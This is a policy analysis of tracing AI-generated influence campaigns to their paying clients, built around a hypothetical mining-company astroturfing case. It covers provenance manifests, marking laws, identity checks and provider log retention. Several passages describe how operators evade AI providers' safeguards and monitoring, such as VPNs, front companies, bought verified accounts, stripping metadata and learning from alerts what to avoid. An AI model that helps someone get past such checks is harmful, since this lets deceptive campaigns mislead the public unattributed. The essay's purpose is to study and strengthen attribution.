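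2. It computes a hash of the picture and stores this as another assertion, which ties the manifest to that one file.
3. It lists the assertions in a "claim", which must also name the software.
4. It signs the claim with a private key and attaches a certificate that identifies the key's owner, the "signer".
5. If possible, it adds a trusted timestamp, so that people can still verify the signature after the certificate expires.

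Anyone who checks the signature can tell who signed the manifest and whether the manifest or the picture has changed since, but not whether the manifest's assertions are true.

If someone edits the picture in another program that supports the standard, that program creates a second manifest, lists the first as an "ingredient" and signs the result. The first manifest stays in the file, so a reader can trace the picture back to its origin. An editor can redact some earlier assertions, such as a location, but not the list of actions or the hash, and the new claim must record any redaction.

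The signer is normally the company that made the software or hardware, according to *Identity Assertion* (2024), a companion standard from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). For an AI-generated picture, that company is the provider or the maker of an application built on the provider's model.

### Where a name could go

Early versions of the standard had fields for people. In January 2024, version 2.0 removed the field that listed the actors behind each action, and C2PA introduced a default list of trusted certificates meant for hardware and software. A manifest can still identify a person or organisation in four ways:

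- **The signing certificate.** Software that checks manifests can accept certificates beyond the default list, so an organisation can sign in its own name. For example, IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, keeps a list of verified news publishers.
- **Details that somebody typed in.** The software can include these, but it lists them separately as "gathered" assertions, which the standard doesn't attribute to the signer. If the content shop in the mining example typed "Photo: Friends of the Valley", a valid signature would not show that the group took the picture.
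- **An identity assertion.** CAWG's standard lets someone prove that they control a digital identity and record their role in making the file.
- **A custom assertion.** Companies can define their own, so a provider could add a customer's account number, or a code that only the provider can decode.

C2PA requires the signer's identity and the software's name but leaves the user's identity optional. It strongly encourages companies to let creators decide whether to include certain information. In a white paper, C2PA (2025) says that its specifications do not define how companies implement them.

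A customer code in a custom assertion would have advantages over a per-customer watermark. It would work as well with 100 million customers as with ten, and it would almost never match the wrong customer by chance. An outsider couldn't forge it without the provider's signing key, although content generated from a stolen account would still carry the victim's code. However, the code would be stored as metadata, which takes no skill to remove.

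### One campaign image

Suppose the content shop asks an image model for a picture to accompany its two hundred comments, showing children fishing in a clear river with the mine behind them. The provider attaches a manifest that records which of its tools made the picture, when it was made and that it was made by AI. The manifest contains nothing about the content shop, the PR firm or the mining company.

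The shop then adds a slogan. If its editing program supports C2PA, the program adds a second manifest to the chain. Otherwise, it may discard the first manifest or leave it attached to a picture that no longer matches the hash. A screenshot has no manifest, because it is a new file. An editing program can also sign a valid manifest that omits the picture's AI origin, because the specification doesn't require that field.

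Next, one of the forty fake residents posts the picture. Social networks commonly resize and compress uploaded images, and often discard the metadata when they do. A network might read the manifest first and show an "AI-generated" label, but a journalist who saves the picture from the post may get a copy without the manifest.

The provider can make a lost manifest recoverable by keeping a copy in a database and either putting an invisible watermark in the picture or storing a fingerprint computed from its visual features. A later search can match the picture to the stored manifest, even if the picture has been resized. C2PA calls this a durable Content Credential. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), which the American agency wrote with Australian, Canadian and British cyber security agencies, favours this approach. But the recovered manifest contains only what the original did, so the journalist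 would learn which tool made the picture but not whose account it came from.

### What the platforms recognise

In March 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested whether social networks labelled the output of well-known AI tools. The results below come from IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*.

| Source of the content | Platforms that recognised it | Platforms that missed it |
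|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube (all images and videos) | None named |
| Google | LinkedIn (all content) | Pinterest |
| Meta AI | Pinterest; Instagram (some images) | LinkedIn, TikTok, YouTube |

LinkedIn and Pinterest tied for the best overall result, but each missed one of the three companies, partly because the companies use different formats. OpenAI and Google both use C2PA manifests but follow different versions of the specification. Meta uses an older photo-metadata field, which Instagram reads and LinkedIn does not. Pinterest reads both formats but couldn't interpret Google's more complex manifests.

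These failures should be fixable, since platforms can be updated to read another format. They also seem to come from easy cases, in which nobody had tried to hide the picture's origin. The test measured whether platforms label AI content, which is the lowest attribution level, so a platform could have scored perfectly without identifying any customer.

### Why plain text is harder

A picture file has a standard place for metadata, but a comment box accepts only characters. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification offers a workaround using Unicode variation selectors, special characters that software doesn't display. A program can encode the whole manifest as a string of these characters and attach it to the text. If someone copies the entire text, the hidden manifest may be copied too.

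Embedding a manifest as invisible characters would work poorly for a social media post. If a manifest takes up 5,000 bytes and each byte becomes one invisible character, a 280-character comment would need 5,000 more characters, and many sites would shorten or reject it. The content shop could also delete the invisible characters with a simple script, or retype the comment. Even an honest user who corrected a typo would break the match between the text and its hash. The signature would then show only that the provider had signed something, not that it had signed this version of the comment.

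A text watermark survives copying better, but a single comment is too short for one to identify the customer.

### What the marking laws require

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that the content is artificial. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, kept that date for new systems but gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty.

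A voluntary code of practice gives guidance on meeting these duties. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Jones Day expects it to become an important reference for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling AI-Generated*, 2026).

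The act also puts duties on "deployers", the people or organisations that use an AI system, who are often the provider's customers. They must disclose deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They have to disclose only that AI made the content, not who they are or who paid them. The text rule also exempts publications that a human has reviewed and for which somebody holds editorial responsibility. The content shop might try to rely on this exemption by arguing that its staff read every comment before posting it. Only the EU's separate rules on political advertising require disclosure of the sponsor.

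California's AI Transparency Act requires more detail but covers less content. It began to apply in August 2026, and the state rewrote much of it on 30 September. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 1000* (2026), providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time, and a unique identifier. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. These requirements apply only where technically feasible. The law now covers any generative AI system publicly accessible in California, rather than only those with more than a million monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

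The Californian law doesn't require marks on text. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* quotes the chairs of the European code's marking group, who describe the two sets of rules as aligned. That may be fair for pictures, but the mining comments would need a mark under the European rules but not the Californian ones.

From January 2027, a companion law will require large platforms to detect provenance data and show users whether it identifies content as AI-generated. CalMatters' *AB 2713* (2026) also contains a ban on knowingly stripping information about the system from content, again where technically feasible. If platforms comply, the manifest on the fishing picture should survive the upload, although the law makes no difference if the shop posted a screenshot. Platforms need not keep or display personal information, but the ban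 on stripping covers digital signatures, which the act defines as identifying a "user or entity". It is therefore unclear whether a platform could remove a person's signed identity assertion.

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Article 5 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a hidden label in the file's metadata with the provider's name or code and a content number. Platforms must check for this label and warn users about AI-generated content. They also add their own name or code and another reference number to the metadata, according to the translation in ETO AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*. Investigators could therefore use an intact file to trace a picture to both the company that generated it and a platform that carried it.

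| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must text carry a mark? | Yes | No | Yes, a visible notice, plus metadata in files |
| What the hidden mark must convey | That AI generated or altered the content | Provider, system and version, time, unique identifier | Type of content, provider's name or code, content number |
| Does it identify the tool? | Not necessarily | Yes | Not necessarily |
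| Does it identify the provider? | Not necessarily, though a provider's own detector would | Yes | Yes |
| Does it identify the customer? | No | No | No, unless the customer is itself a "provider" under the measures |

The exception in the last row matters in a supply chain. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates a definition of "provider" that includes any organisation or individual offering AI generation to the public. In the mining example, the provider could be the maker of the writing application, which is a customer of the cloud service. The Chinese label might therefore identify the application maker but would not identify the content shop.

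### What a content number could reveal

The identifiers in the Californian and Chinese labels don't name anyone, but a provider could keep a list that links each one to the account that requested the content. An investigator with an intact copy of the fishing picture could ask the provider to look up its identifier. The provider wouldn't need to search for similar pictures or store any prompts, and the risk of identifying the wrong account would be very low. A C2PA manifest also has a unique identifier, so a provider could do the same wherever it uses that standard.

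California's law doesn't require such a list. It does require providers to offer a free tool for checking content, but the tool may not output personal information unless the person has expressly agreed. The provider also may not keep personal information from files that people check, beyond what it strictly needs to comply with the law. A journalist could use the tool to confirm which system made the picture, but would need some other procedure to find the account.

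These privacy rules protect people more than companies, because California law defines "personal information" as information about individuals and households. The definition would cover a freelancer's name, but probably not the name of a registered content company doing the same job.

Another clause forbids providers from requiring more personal information for access to their systems than is strictly necessary to comply with the act. Read literally, this could stop a provider from demanding a passport for any other reason, including fraud prevention, though a court may well read it more narrowly.

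China's rules do more to identify the customer. Technology's Legal Edge's *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (2025) explains that users can ask for content without a visible label. The provider must then keep records, including who received the content, for at least six months. Separate Chinese rules require services that generate synthetic media to verify their users' identities. The label contains only the provider's name and a number, but the authorities can probably trace that number to a person much more easily than in Europe or California.

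### Should the file include a name?

People who want identity in the metadata argue that a tool's name does little to help readers judge a message. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713* (2026), an analysis for California's legislature, mentions targeted political disinformation among the harms of synthetic content, and a label that identifies only the system doesn't show who targeted whom. News publishers have a more practical reason to want their names in the metadata, since a signature helps readers tell a genuine report from a fake one that uses the publisher's logo.

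Rights groups worry about what happens to provenance information after it is recorded. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* treats Content Credentials as a new source of data that others can store and use, and discusses the decision to move identity outside the core standard. Someone who films police violence might want to prove that the video is authentic without telling the police who filmed it. Redacting the name from a later version doesn't help if the original is already circulating. California's lawmakers acknowledged this problem and require providers to warn users that personal information can't be retracted from copies already in circulation.

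Journalists want both credit for their work and protection for the people who supply their material. IPTC's guidance on Content Credentials covers publisher identity and protecting people when they record material.

These positions are compatible as long as identity remains optional, since a newspaper can sign its photographs and a witness can leave their name out. They would conflict if platforms began to treat unsigned content as suspicious, because witnesses would then have to risk their safety to be believed.

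Requiring names in the file would be hard to justify as a way of catching covert persuasion. The witness and the newspaper would have to identify themselves, while the content shop could remove its name by taking a screenshot. Even if the shop left its name in, the file would not name the mining company. A number that only the provider can trace would expose fewer people to the public, but anyone who can compel the provider could use it to identify the witness. If the law required providers to keep a list linking these numbers to people, the list's safety would depend on who could demand a lookup.

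## Would identity checks reveal the real client, and who could avoid them?

Logs, customer watermarks and content numbers can all lead to an account, but almost anyone with an email address and a payment card can open one. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks would tie the account to a verified person or company. In the mining example, a check would identify the content shop, but investigators would still have to trace two contracts to reach the mining company.

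### How banks identify their customers

When a company opens a bank account, the bank collects its name, address and registration details and checks them against documents or official records. The bank must also identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. FinCrime Institute's *Verification of Beneficial Ownership* distinguishes identifying these people from verifying them, since a customer can easily invent an owner on a form. American banks have had to do both under a rule that the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) codified in 2016. The rule covers anyone who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one person with significant control over it, such as the chief executive.

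The bank then rates the customer's risk. A company whose owners are hard to identify, for instance, will face more questions than a village bakery. The bank keeps watching for payments that don't fit the customer's stated business, and updates its records when something changes.

Even banks find repeated checks tiresome. In November 2026, FinCEN proposed making permanent an exemption that spares them from collecting owners' details again whenever an existing business customer opens another account. WilmerHale welcomed the proposal in *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), because it saw little value and a lot of friction in asking the same customer twice.

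A model provider could copy all four steps:

| Step | What the provider could do | What it would learn about the content shop |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Check the company's registration and an employee's ID | Its registered name and address |
| Beneficial ownership | Ask who owns or controls it, and verify the answer | The owner's name |
| Risk rating | Ask what it will use the model for | That it sells "marketing content" |
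| Continuing review | Compare its requests with that description | That a marketing firm is writing as forty residents |

The continuing review is the most likely to expose the campaign, but it depends on reading prompts, which providers already do without knowing anyone's name.

None of the steps identifies the mining company, which is only a client of the shop's client. Even if it owned part of the shop, the ownership test could miss it, because five partners with a fifth each would all fall below the 25% threshold.

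Banks can also see payments that a model provider can't. The shop's bank sees the PR firm's payment arrive, and the PR firm's bank sees the mining company's. The provider sees only the shop's payment for its own subscription. The provider's identity check is still useful because it establishes the shop's legal name, which a court or regulator can use to demand the shop's bank records and then the PR firm's.

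### Making agencies declare their clients

A legislature could go further and require anyone who generates political content for someone else to tell the provider who the client is. In the mining example, an honest content shop would name the PR firm, which may be the only client it knows. So the rule would also have to make each business pass the original client's name down the chain, much as the EU already requires for political adverts.

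A dishonest shop would leave the field blank or lie. It could name an environmental group, and the provider's records would then falsely identify that group as the client. The provider could guard against this by asking the named client to confirm the commission. If the mining company confirmed it, it would find it harder to claim later that it knew nothing about the online work.

Someone would also have to decide what counts as political. A request for "forty short comments supporting the project" doesn't show that the project needs a permit. A definition broad enough to cover that request would also include translators, speechwriters and agencies working for charities, who would all have to reveal their clients to an AI company.

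The rule would work best on established firms with something to lose. LKM, the French agency whose customers Anthropic could not confirm, would have had to name them or risk a penalty. Prosecutors might find it easier to prove that a declaration was false than that a campaign was deceptive. The unidentified Kenyan operator would probably have declared nothing.

A declaration rule therefore makes most sense where the law already requires sponsors to be named, because the agency has to know the client anyway. Elsewhere, agencies would mostly declare clients who have nothing to hide.

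### What providers check now

TechRadar reported that Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents in April 2026. The original version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* covered only individuals, who needed a physical government ID and sometimes had to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, holds the images. Anthropic has since added checks on organisations, which must supply a legal name, an address and a registration number but are not required to name their owners.

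Anthropic doesn't check every user's identity. It may ask for documents when someone tries to use certain capabilities, or as part of its routine checks for abuse. When it extended the requirement in July 2026, the change applied to consumer plans but not to business plans or API access, according to *Your Anonymous AI Usage Is Coming To An End* (Welsch, 2026).

Export controls have added to the pressure for identity checks. In June, the US Commerce Department restricted who could use Claude Fable 5. Welsch explains that Anthropic temporarily disabled the model worldwide because it had no way to verify its users' identities. A nationality check can show whether someone is allowed to use a powerful model, but it doesn't stop an eligible user from writing fake comments with it.

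OpenAI started earlier, launching organisation verification in April 2025 as a condition for using some advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says the company may now ask a business for official documents, a registration number and an account of what the business does or how it will use OpenAI's services. OpenAI may then compare the answers with official registers and screen the business for risk. These checks resemble a bank's, except that OpenAI doesn't list owners or clients among the details it wants.

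Failing the check has little effect, though, because a business that OpenAI doesn't approve can keep the access it already has. The content shop needs only short comments, so it could stay with an ordinary model and never verify. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* explains that the company does sometimes ask ordinary users for ID to make sure they are eligible for its services.

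Both companies check only the account holder. If the content shop works through a writing application, a developer can verify at most the application maker. If the application maker buys access through a cloud service, the cloud company deals with it directly instead. Welsch suggests that application makers check their own users and pass the result to the AI company.

If the application maker checked its users' identities, it could find the content shop. But it would lose a paying customer whenever someone refused, so it would have reason to check lightly unless the AI company audited a sample of the application's users.

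### What governments have proposed

The US Commerce Department came closest to imposing bank-style checks in January 2024, when it proposed a rule for companies that rent out computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, would require cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, meaning anyone with a 25% stake or substantial control. They would also have to collect payment details, phone numbers and internet addresses, and keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. Foreign resellers would have to run the same checks.

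The proposal covers services on which customers can run software they choose. That would include a server that the content shop rented to run an open-weight model, which is one of the main ways to avoid a provider's checks. It probably wouldn't include a subscription to a writing application or a model API that only returns text. The proposal also lists generating disinformation among the malicious uses of large AI models.

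The rule's main limitation is that it exempts accounts whose holder and beneficial owners are all American. It would not apply if both the content shop and its owner were in Arizona.

The Record reported that cloud companies objected to the cost and argued that sophisticated actors would fool them with fake identities. In ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers*, the technology executive Jeff Watkins predicted that foreign users would hide behind American "umbrella companies" and virtual private networks (VPNs), or move to data centres elsewhere. An American shell company would not be enough, because the exemption also depends on the beneficial owners. The foreign user would also need an American willing to pose as the owner, which is harder to arrange but still possible.

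The proposal then stalled. The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists no later step. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, one of the two executive orders behind the proposal.

Gottheimer (2026) revived part of the idea in a bill in the House of Representatives in January 2026. It would make US cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report to the intelligence agencies and the US cybersecurity agency when a customer was associated with a "specified foreign entity", a category borrowed from tax law. The bill doesn't require companies to find beneficial owners, and it leaves the details to the Commerce Department. Its stated purpose is to address foreign organisations' use of American data centres to train AI models, so it would help intelligence agencies more than a regional council.

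Age checks serve a different purpose from identity checks, though the two sometimes use the same documents. The GUARD Act, a US Senate bill introduced in 2025, would make chatbot companies verify users' ages to protect children. A company could confirm that someone is an adult and then discard the name. The content shop's staff are presumably adults, so they would pass.

### How operators get around checks

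Most of the operators that AI companies have exposed faced fairly weak checks, so cheap methods were enough to get past them. The table shows what might change if a provider required an ID from a supported country for every account and accepted each ID only once.

| Method | Known example | Effect of a strict check |
|---|---|---|
| VPN | The Russian operators of "Dark Clark" | They would also need a document from a supported country |
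| Foreign phone number | Staff of Iranian state institutions | A phone number would no longer be enough |
| Rotated accounts | One operator in Bangladesh with 29 accounts | The operator would need 29 people, or forged or stolen documents |
| Third-party access | Resold chatbot access, stolen API keys | Little, because the check identifies the reseller or the victim |
| Front company | Chinese users posing as a Hong Kong consultancy | An invented firm would probably fail, but a registered one could pass |

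OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but Bot Mutiny notes that the Dark Clark operators got in using VPNs. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that the Russian users who promoted the International Burke Institute also used VPNs. These cases show that blocking a country's internet addresses doesn't keep out motivated users. They are weaker evidence against document checks, because the operators may never have faced one.

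Checking a customer's documents could miss the real client. In February 2026, OpenAI described a group of users who drafted emails to American officials and policy analysts in the name of the Hong Kong consultancy "Nimbus Hub Consulting", which had a website and staff profiles on LinkedIn. A certificate of incorporation would have supported this cover story, but the users' prompts cast doubt on it because they were written in the simplified characters of mainland China rather than the traditional ones normally used in Hong Kong. The users also mostly worked mainland office hours.

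Strict checks would probably have helped most with small operators. The Kenyan operator might well have handed over a genuine ID or given up, and either would have been an improvement. Checks would have added much less with LKM and BBS, the Turkish firm that sold an election platform, because Anthropic already knew which companies they were.

Checks would also make verified accounts worth buying or stealing. An operator could pay students to verify accounts and hand over the passwords. If the operator used one of those accounts to write propaganda, the provider's records would link the text to a student's passport. A passport looks like much better evidence than a payment card, so an innocent account holder would have a harder time disputing the link.

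### Would operators just use another model?

The most serious objection to identity checks is that they apply only to customers of providers that run them. Everyone else can download an open-weight model, so the strength of the objection depends partly on how much worse those models are at persuasion.

Recent measurements suggest that the best open-weight models are not very much worse than the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the best open-weight models on an index that combines several tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These gaps grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights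 came out on 4 November.

The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. In October, it estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity skills, so the gap depends partly on the task. Either way, the content shop could avoid showing its ID by using a model about as good as the best ones from earlier the same year.

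A client that avoided identity checks by using an open model probably wouldn't notice a difference in quality. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that both open and closed models can handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, even the small Llama 3.1 8B, with further training, was roughly as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o.

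The quality of the writing may not matter much. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI noted that some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. It thought the difference was more likely due to the popularity of the accounts that posted them than to the use of AI. The hard part of creating the forty fake residents is building accounts that look local. A better model might help more with a chatbot that argues with people at length, or an AI agent that runs a campaign for days without supervision.

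In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it was increasingly seeing operators combine different AI models. For example, the operators of the Russian campaign "Stop News" split video scripts into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a video prompt for each. OpenAI believes they meant to give these prompts to another company's model, but it could not confirm which one.

The user linked to Chinese law enforcement still used ChatGPT to edit status reports, although colleagues apparently ran models on their own machines, and Dark Clark's operators used VPNs to reach OpenAI's models. They evidently found these models convenient enough to justify some risk and effort, even with alternatives available. A provider's identity check might therefore deter some operators without driving them to set up their own model. But providing a passport and a selfie is a much bigger obstacle than using a VPN,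 so past behaviour is a poor guide to how many would stay.

### What hosting services could check

Customers who leave a closed provider may still be visible to another company. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need about 550 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has. Most people who want to use a model that large therefore have to rent access from a hosting service.

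A host that runs the model for its customers receives their prompts, so it could keep logs for a time, look for batches of invented residents, and ask suspicious customers for ID, as closed providers do. A company that rents out bare servers normally doesn't see the prompts, but it could still verify who is renting and keep payment records, which is roughly what the 2024 proposal would have required for foreign customers. Investigators would need other evidence to lead them to the server before they could use those records.

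These checks have the same weakness as the providers' own, because the content shop could choose a host in a country that doesn't require them. It could also avoid any rule for hosts by running a smaller model on its own computer. Llama 3.1 8B, compressed in the same way, needs about four gigabytes, so it runs on a decent laptop, and it can easily write two hundred short comments.

Strict checks could even make clients harder to find. If OpenAI had demanded a passport at sign-up, Dark Clark's operators might have written their revealing internal reports on their own machines, and OpenAI might never have heard of the Social Research Center. A provider might do better to keep sign-up easy and ask for documents only when an account starts writing as forty different residents.

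Even then, the request would warn the operator that someone had noticed. Investigators who want the client's name might prefer to keep reading the prompts for another week, while the content shop goes on posting comments.

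## Can records be kept without exposing confidential business?

Investigators can keep reading a suspicious account's prompts only if the provider stores them, and many large customers insist that it shouldn't, mostly for good reasons. An honest advertising agency preparing a product launch sends a model much the same material as a content shop does, including the client's name, the strategy and drafts in several voices. If the provider keeps this for a month, a hacker could steal it, an employee could read it, or a competitor could demand it in a lawsuit, possibly before the campaign starts.

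Regulated businesses also worry about material that only certain people may see. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives as examples privileged legal material (confidential exchanges between lawyers and clients), non-public information and drug-safety reports. Customers told Anthropic that their staff already had the training and clearance to review such material, and that having another company hold their data meant notifying all their own customers and updating contracts.

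The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets companies use outside suppliers to store data under certain conditions. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore probably overgeneralizes when it reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt models with compulsory data storage because it would breach the GDPR and other privacy rules. But meeting the GDPR's conditions takes work, and lawyers also have professional duties. The Illinois lawyers' regulator, IARDC, warns that human moderators may read providers' abuse logs, and considers systems without such logs generally more appropriate for sensitive information.

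So a provider can't treat a customer's demand for secrecy as a sign of guilt, even though a covert operator would demand it too.

### What providers keep by default

When businesses connect their own software to OpenAI's models, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs the logs to prevent harm. The logs may contain prompts, outputs and the results of automated classifiers. Some features also store conversations until the customer deletes them, so an application maker using them may leave records in place for much longer than it realises.

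Customers can apply to OpenAI for zero data retention (ZDR), which keeps their prompts and outputs out of the abuse logs and switches off some other storage. If OpenAI approves the application, the customer becomes responsible for making sure its own users follow OpenAI's rules. The one fixed exception to ZDR is that OpenAI keeps an uploaded image for staff to review if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in it.

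Under ZDR, OpenAI still has the customer's account details, billing information and usage statistics. If the application maker in the mining example had ZDR, OpenAI might know how heavily the maker used the model on 1 March, but would have no text to compare with the two hundred comments.

Anthropic now keeps text for at least 30 days by default for what it calls "covered models", whose capabilities it considers a large enough advance to need extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of these, including Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. For other models, the customer's existing agreement still applies, which can include zero data retention (ZDR). Amazon's cloud service likewise keeps all traffic to some Claude models and none to others.

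### How the rules changed in 2026

The 30-day rule for covered models began on 9 June 2026. It made little difference to consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, but organisations with ZDR had to give it up for any use of those models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. A provider that checks each request separately and then discards it could miss the pattern.

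By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access in some circumstances, such as after an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records every access. Many regulated customers still objected, as Anthropic had expected. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic acknowledged that the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

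OpenAI did not follow Anthropic. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests without giving OpenAI's staff access to the text. The companies disagreed about who should hold the evidence, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) accepts much of Anthropic's argument, including that some serious risks appear only when a system considers several interactions together.

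Anthropic changed course about two weeks later, at the start of September, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic had commercial reasons to compromise. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the company gets most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The announcement names only customers, their industry group and cloud companies as partners, so it isn't surprising that the system gives customers so much control.

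Neither system had fully replaced the older arrangements by the end of November. OpenAI began introducing Private Safety Processing in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper that month, and its data rules now cite an appendix to one. Under those rules, OpenAI may also withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, with advance written notice.

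In late November, Anthropic was still saying that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would arrive in phases. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) for their own internal business applications. Anthropic currently has less stored text from those customers to search than it had planned in June, and the customers don't yet have to store that text themselves.

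### Who holds the text, and who sees an alert

Under Private Safety Processing, an exchange between a customer and the model goes through up to five steps:

1. The customer's software sends a prompt, and the model replies.
2. A classifier refers the exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it.
3. The system encrypts the prompt and reply and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they expire after 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index entry that points to the record, but no copy.
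4. Automated systems examine related exchanges together.
5. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the type of activity and its severity. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate using its own records.

OpenAI can restrict the account based on that limited signal. A customer that appeals may choose to show OpenAI the text.

With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, by contrast, the customer's own staff follow up any alerts. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of the customer's traffic, which can be kept in the customer's storage under the customer's encryption keys, and send any alerts to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer therefore has to find people to handle them, and that Anthropic hasn't stated how long the window is.

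| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who holds the keys | What the provider's staff can see | Who reviews an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic, or a cloud service such as AWS | The company storing it, unless an eligible customer adds its own keys | Flagged text, through controlled access | Approved reviewers |
| Private Safety Processing, customer storage | The customer | The customer and OpenAI, if the customer turns on its own keys | Type and severity of the alert | The customer; OpenAI decides whether to restrict the account |
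| Private Safety Processing, OpenAI storage (as previewed) | OpenAI | The customer | Type and severity of the alert | The customer; OpenAI decides whether to restrict the account |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | The customer | The customer | No text and apparently no alert | The customer |

OpenAI's rules describe another version, Private Retention, which OpenAI can require instead of ZDR. Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps encrypted text on its servers and bars staff from reading it "unless required by applicable law". So a court might be able to get text from OpenAI that would otherwise exist only in the customer's storage.

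### Could the provider trace an article?

Suppose the content shop also runs a fake local news site, the *Valley Courier*, and has a model write a 500-word article accusing the mine's opponents of taking foreign money. A week later, a journalist brings the article to the provider and asks which customer generated it.

The provider could probably find the account in an ordinary 30-day log, because the article is long and recent. But Anthropic might first have to change its access rules, because it describes its reviewers as responding to automated flags, and this search would start with a journalist's request. If the customer used a covered model through Amazon Bedrock, AWS would hold the stored text, so AWS would have to do the search.

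Under Private Safety Processing, there may be no record to find. An article about a mine looks like ordinary marketing, so a classifier might well not refer it, and a record would then exist only if the sampling rule happened to select it. If OpenAI sampled one request in a hundred, a purely hypothetical rate, the article would have a 1% chance of leaving a record. The shop's two hundred comments would do better. If it requested them one at a time, there would be an 87% chance that at least one was stored, since

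$$1-0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

Even then, the record would be in the customer's storage, and OpenAI's staff couldn't read it without the customer's help. They would also have to know which customer to ask. With a central log, a provider can search every customer's text for a particular article. When thousands of customers each hold their own records, the provider can check a customer it already suspects, but it has no obvious way to tell from the article alone which customer to suspect.

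Enterprise Frontier Safeguards has the same problem, and the customer may also control when the records are deleted. The Stack reports that customers will store the data under their own retention policies, which could allow them to delete the evidence before the journalist calls.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), described the August disagreement as one about where to keep the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert. Gogia added that OpenAI's system was not meant to be a forensic record. It would be unfair to fault the system for that, but anyone who hopes to trace propaganda will still need such a record.

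### When the customer is the suspect

Sending alerts to the customer makes sense when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a bank's stolen API key to write propaganda, the bank wants to know and can stop it. An alert would also help if an employee of a large PR firm were running a covert campaign without permission, as long as it went to the compliance department and not the employee.

If the firm's managers ordered the campaign, however, they would learn from the alert only that the system had detected it. They could ignore the alert or use it to learn which requests to avoid. OpenAI's design is somewhat better because OpenAI also gets a signal and can act on the account. But the signal includes only a category and a severity, so OpenAI would struggle to explain to an outsider what the customer had done.

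Honest intermediaries could be the most common case. If the application maker in the mining example received the alert, it could find and close the content shop's account.

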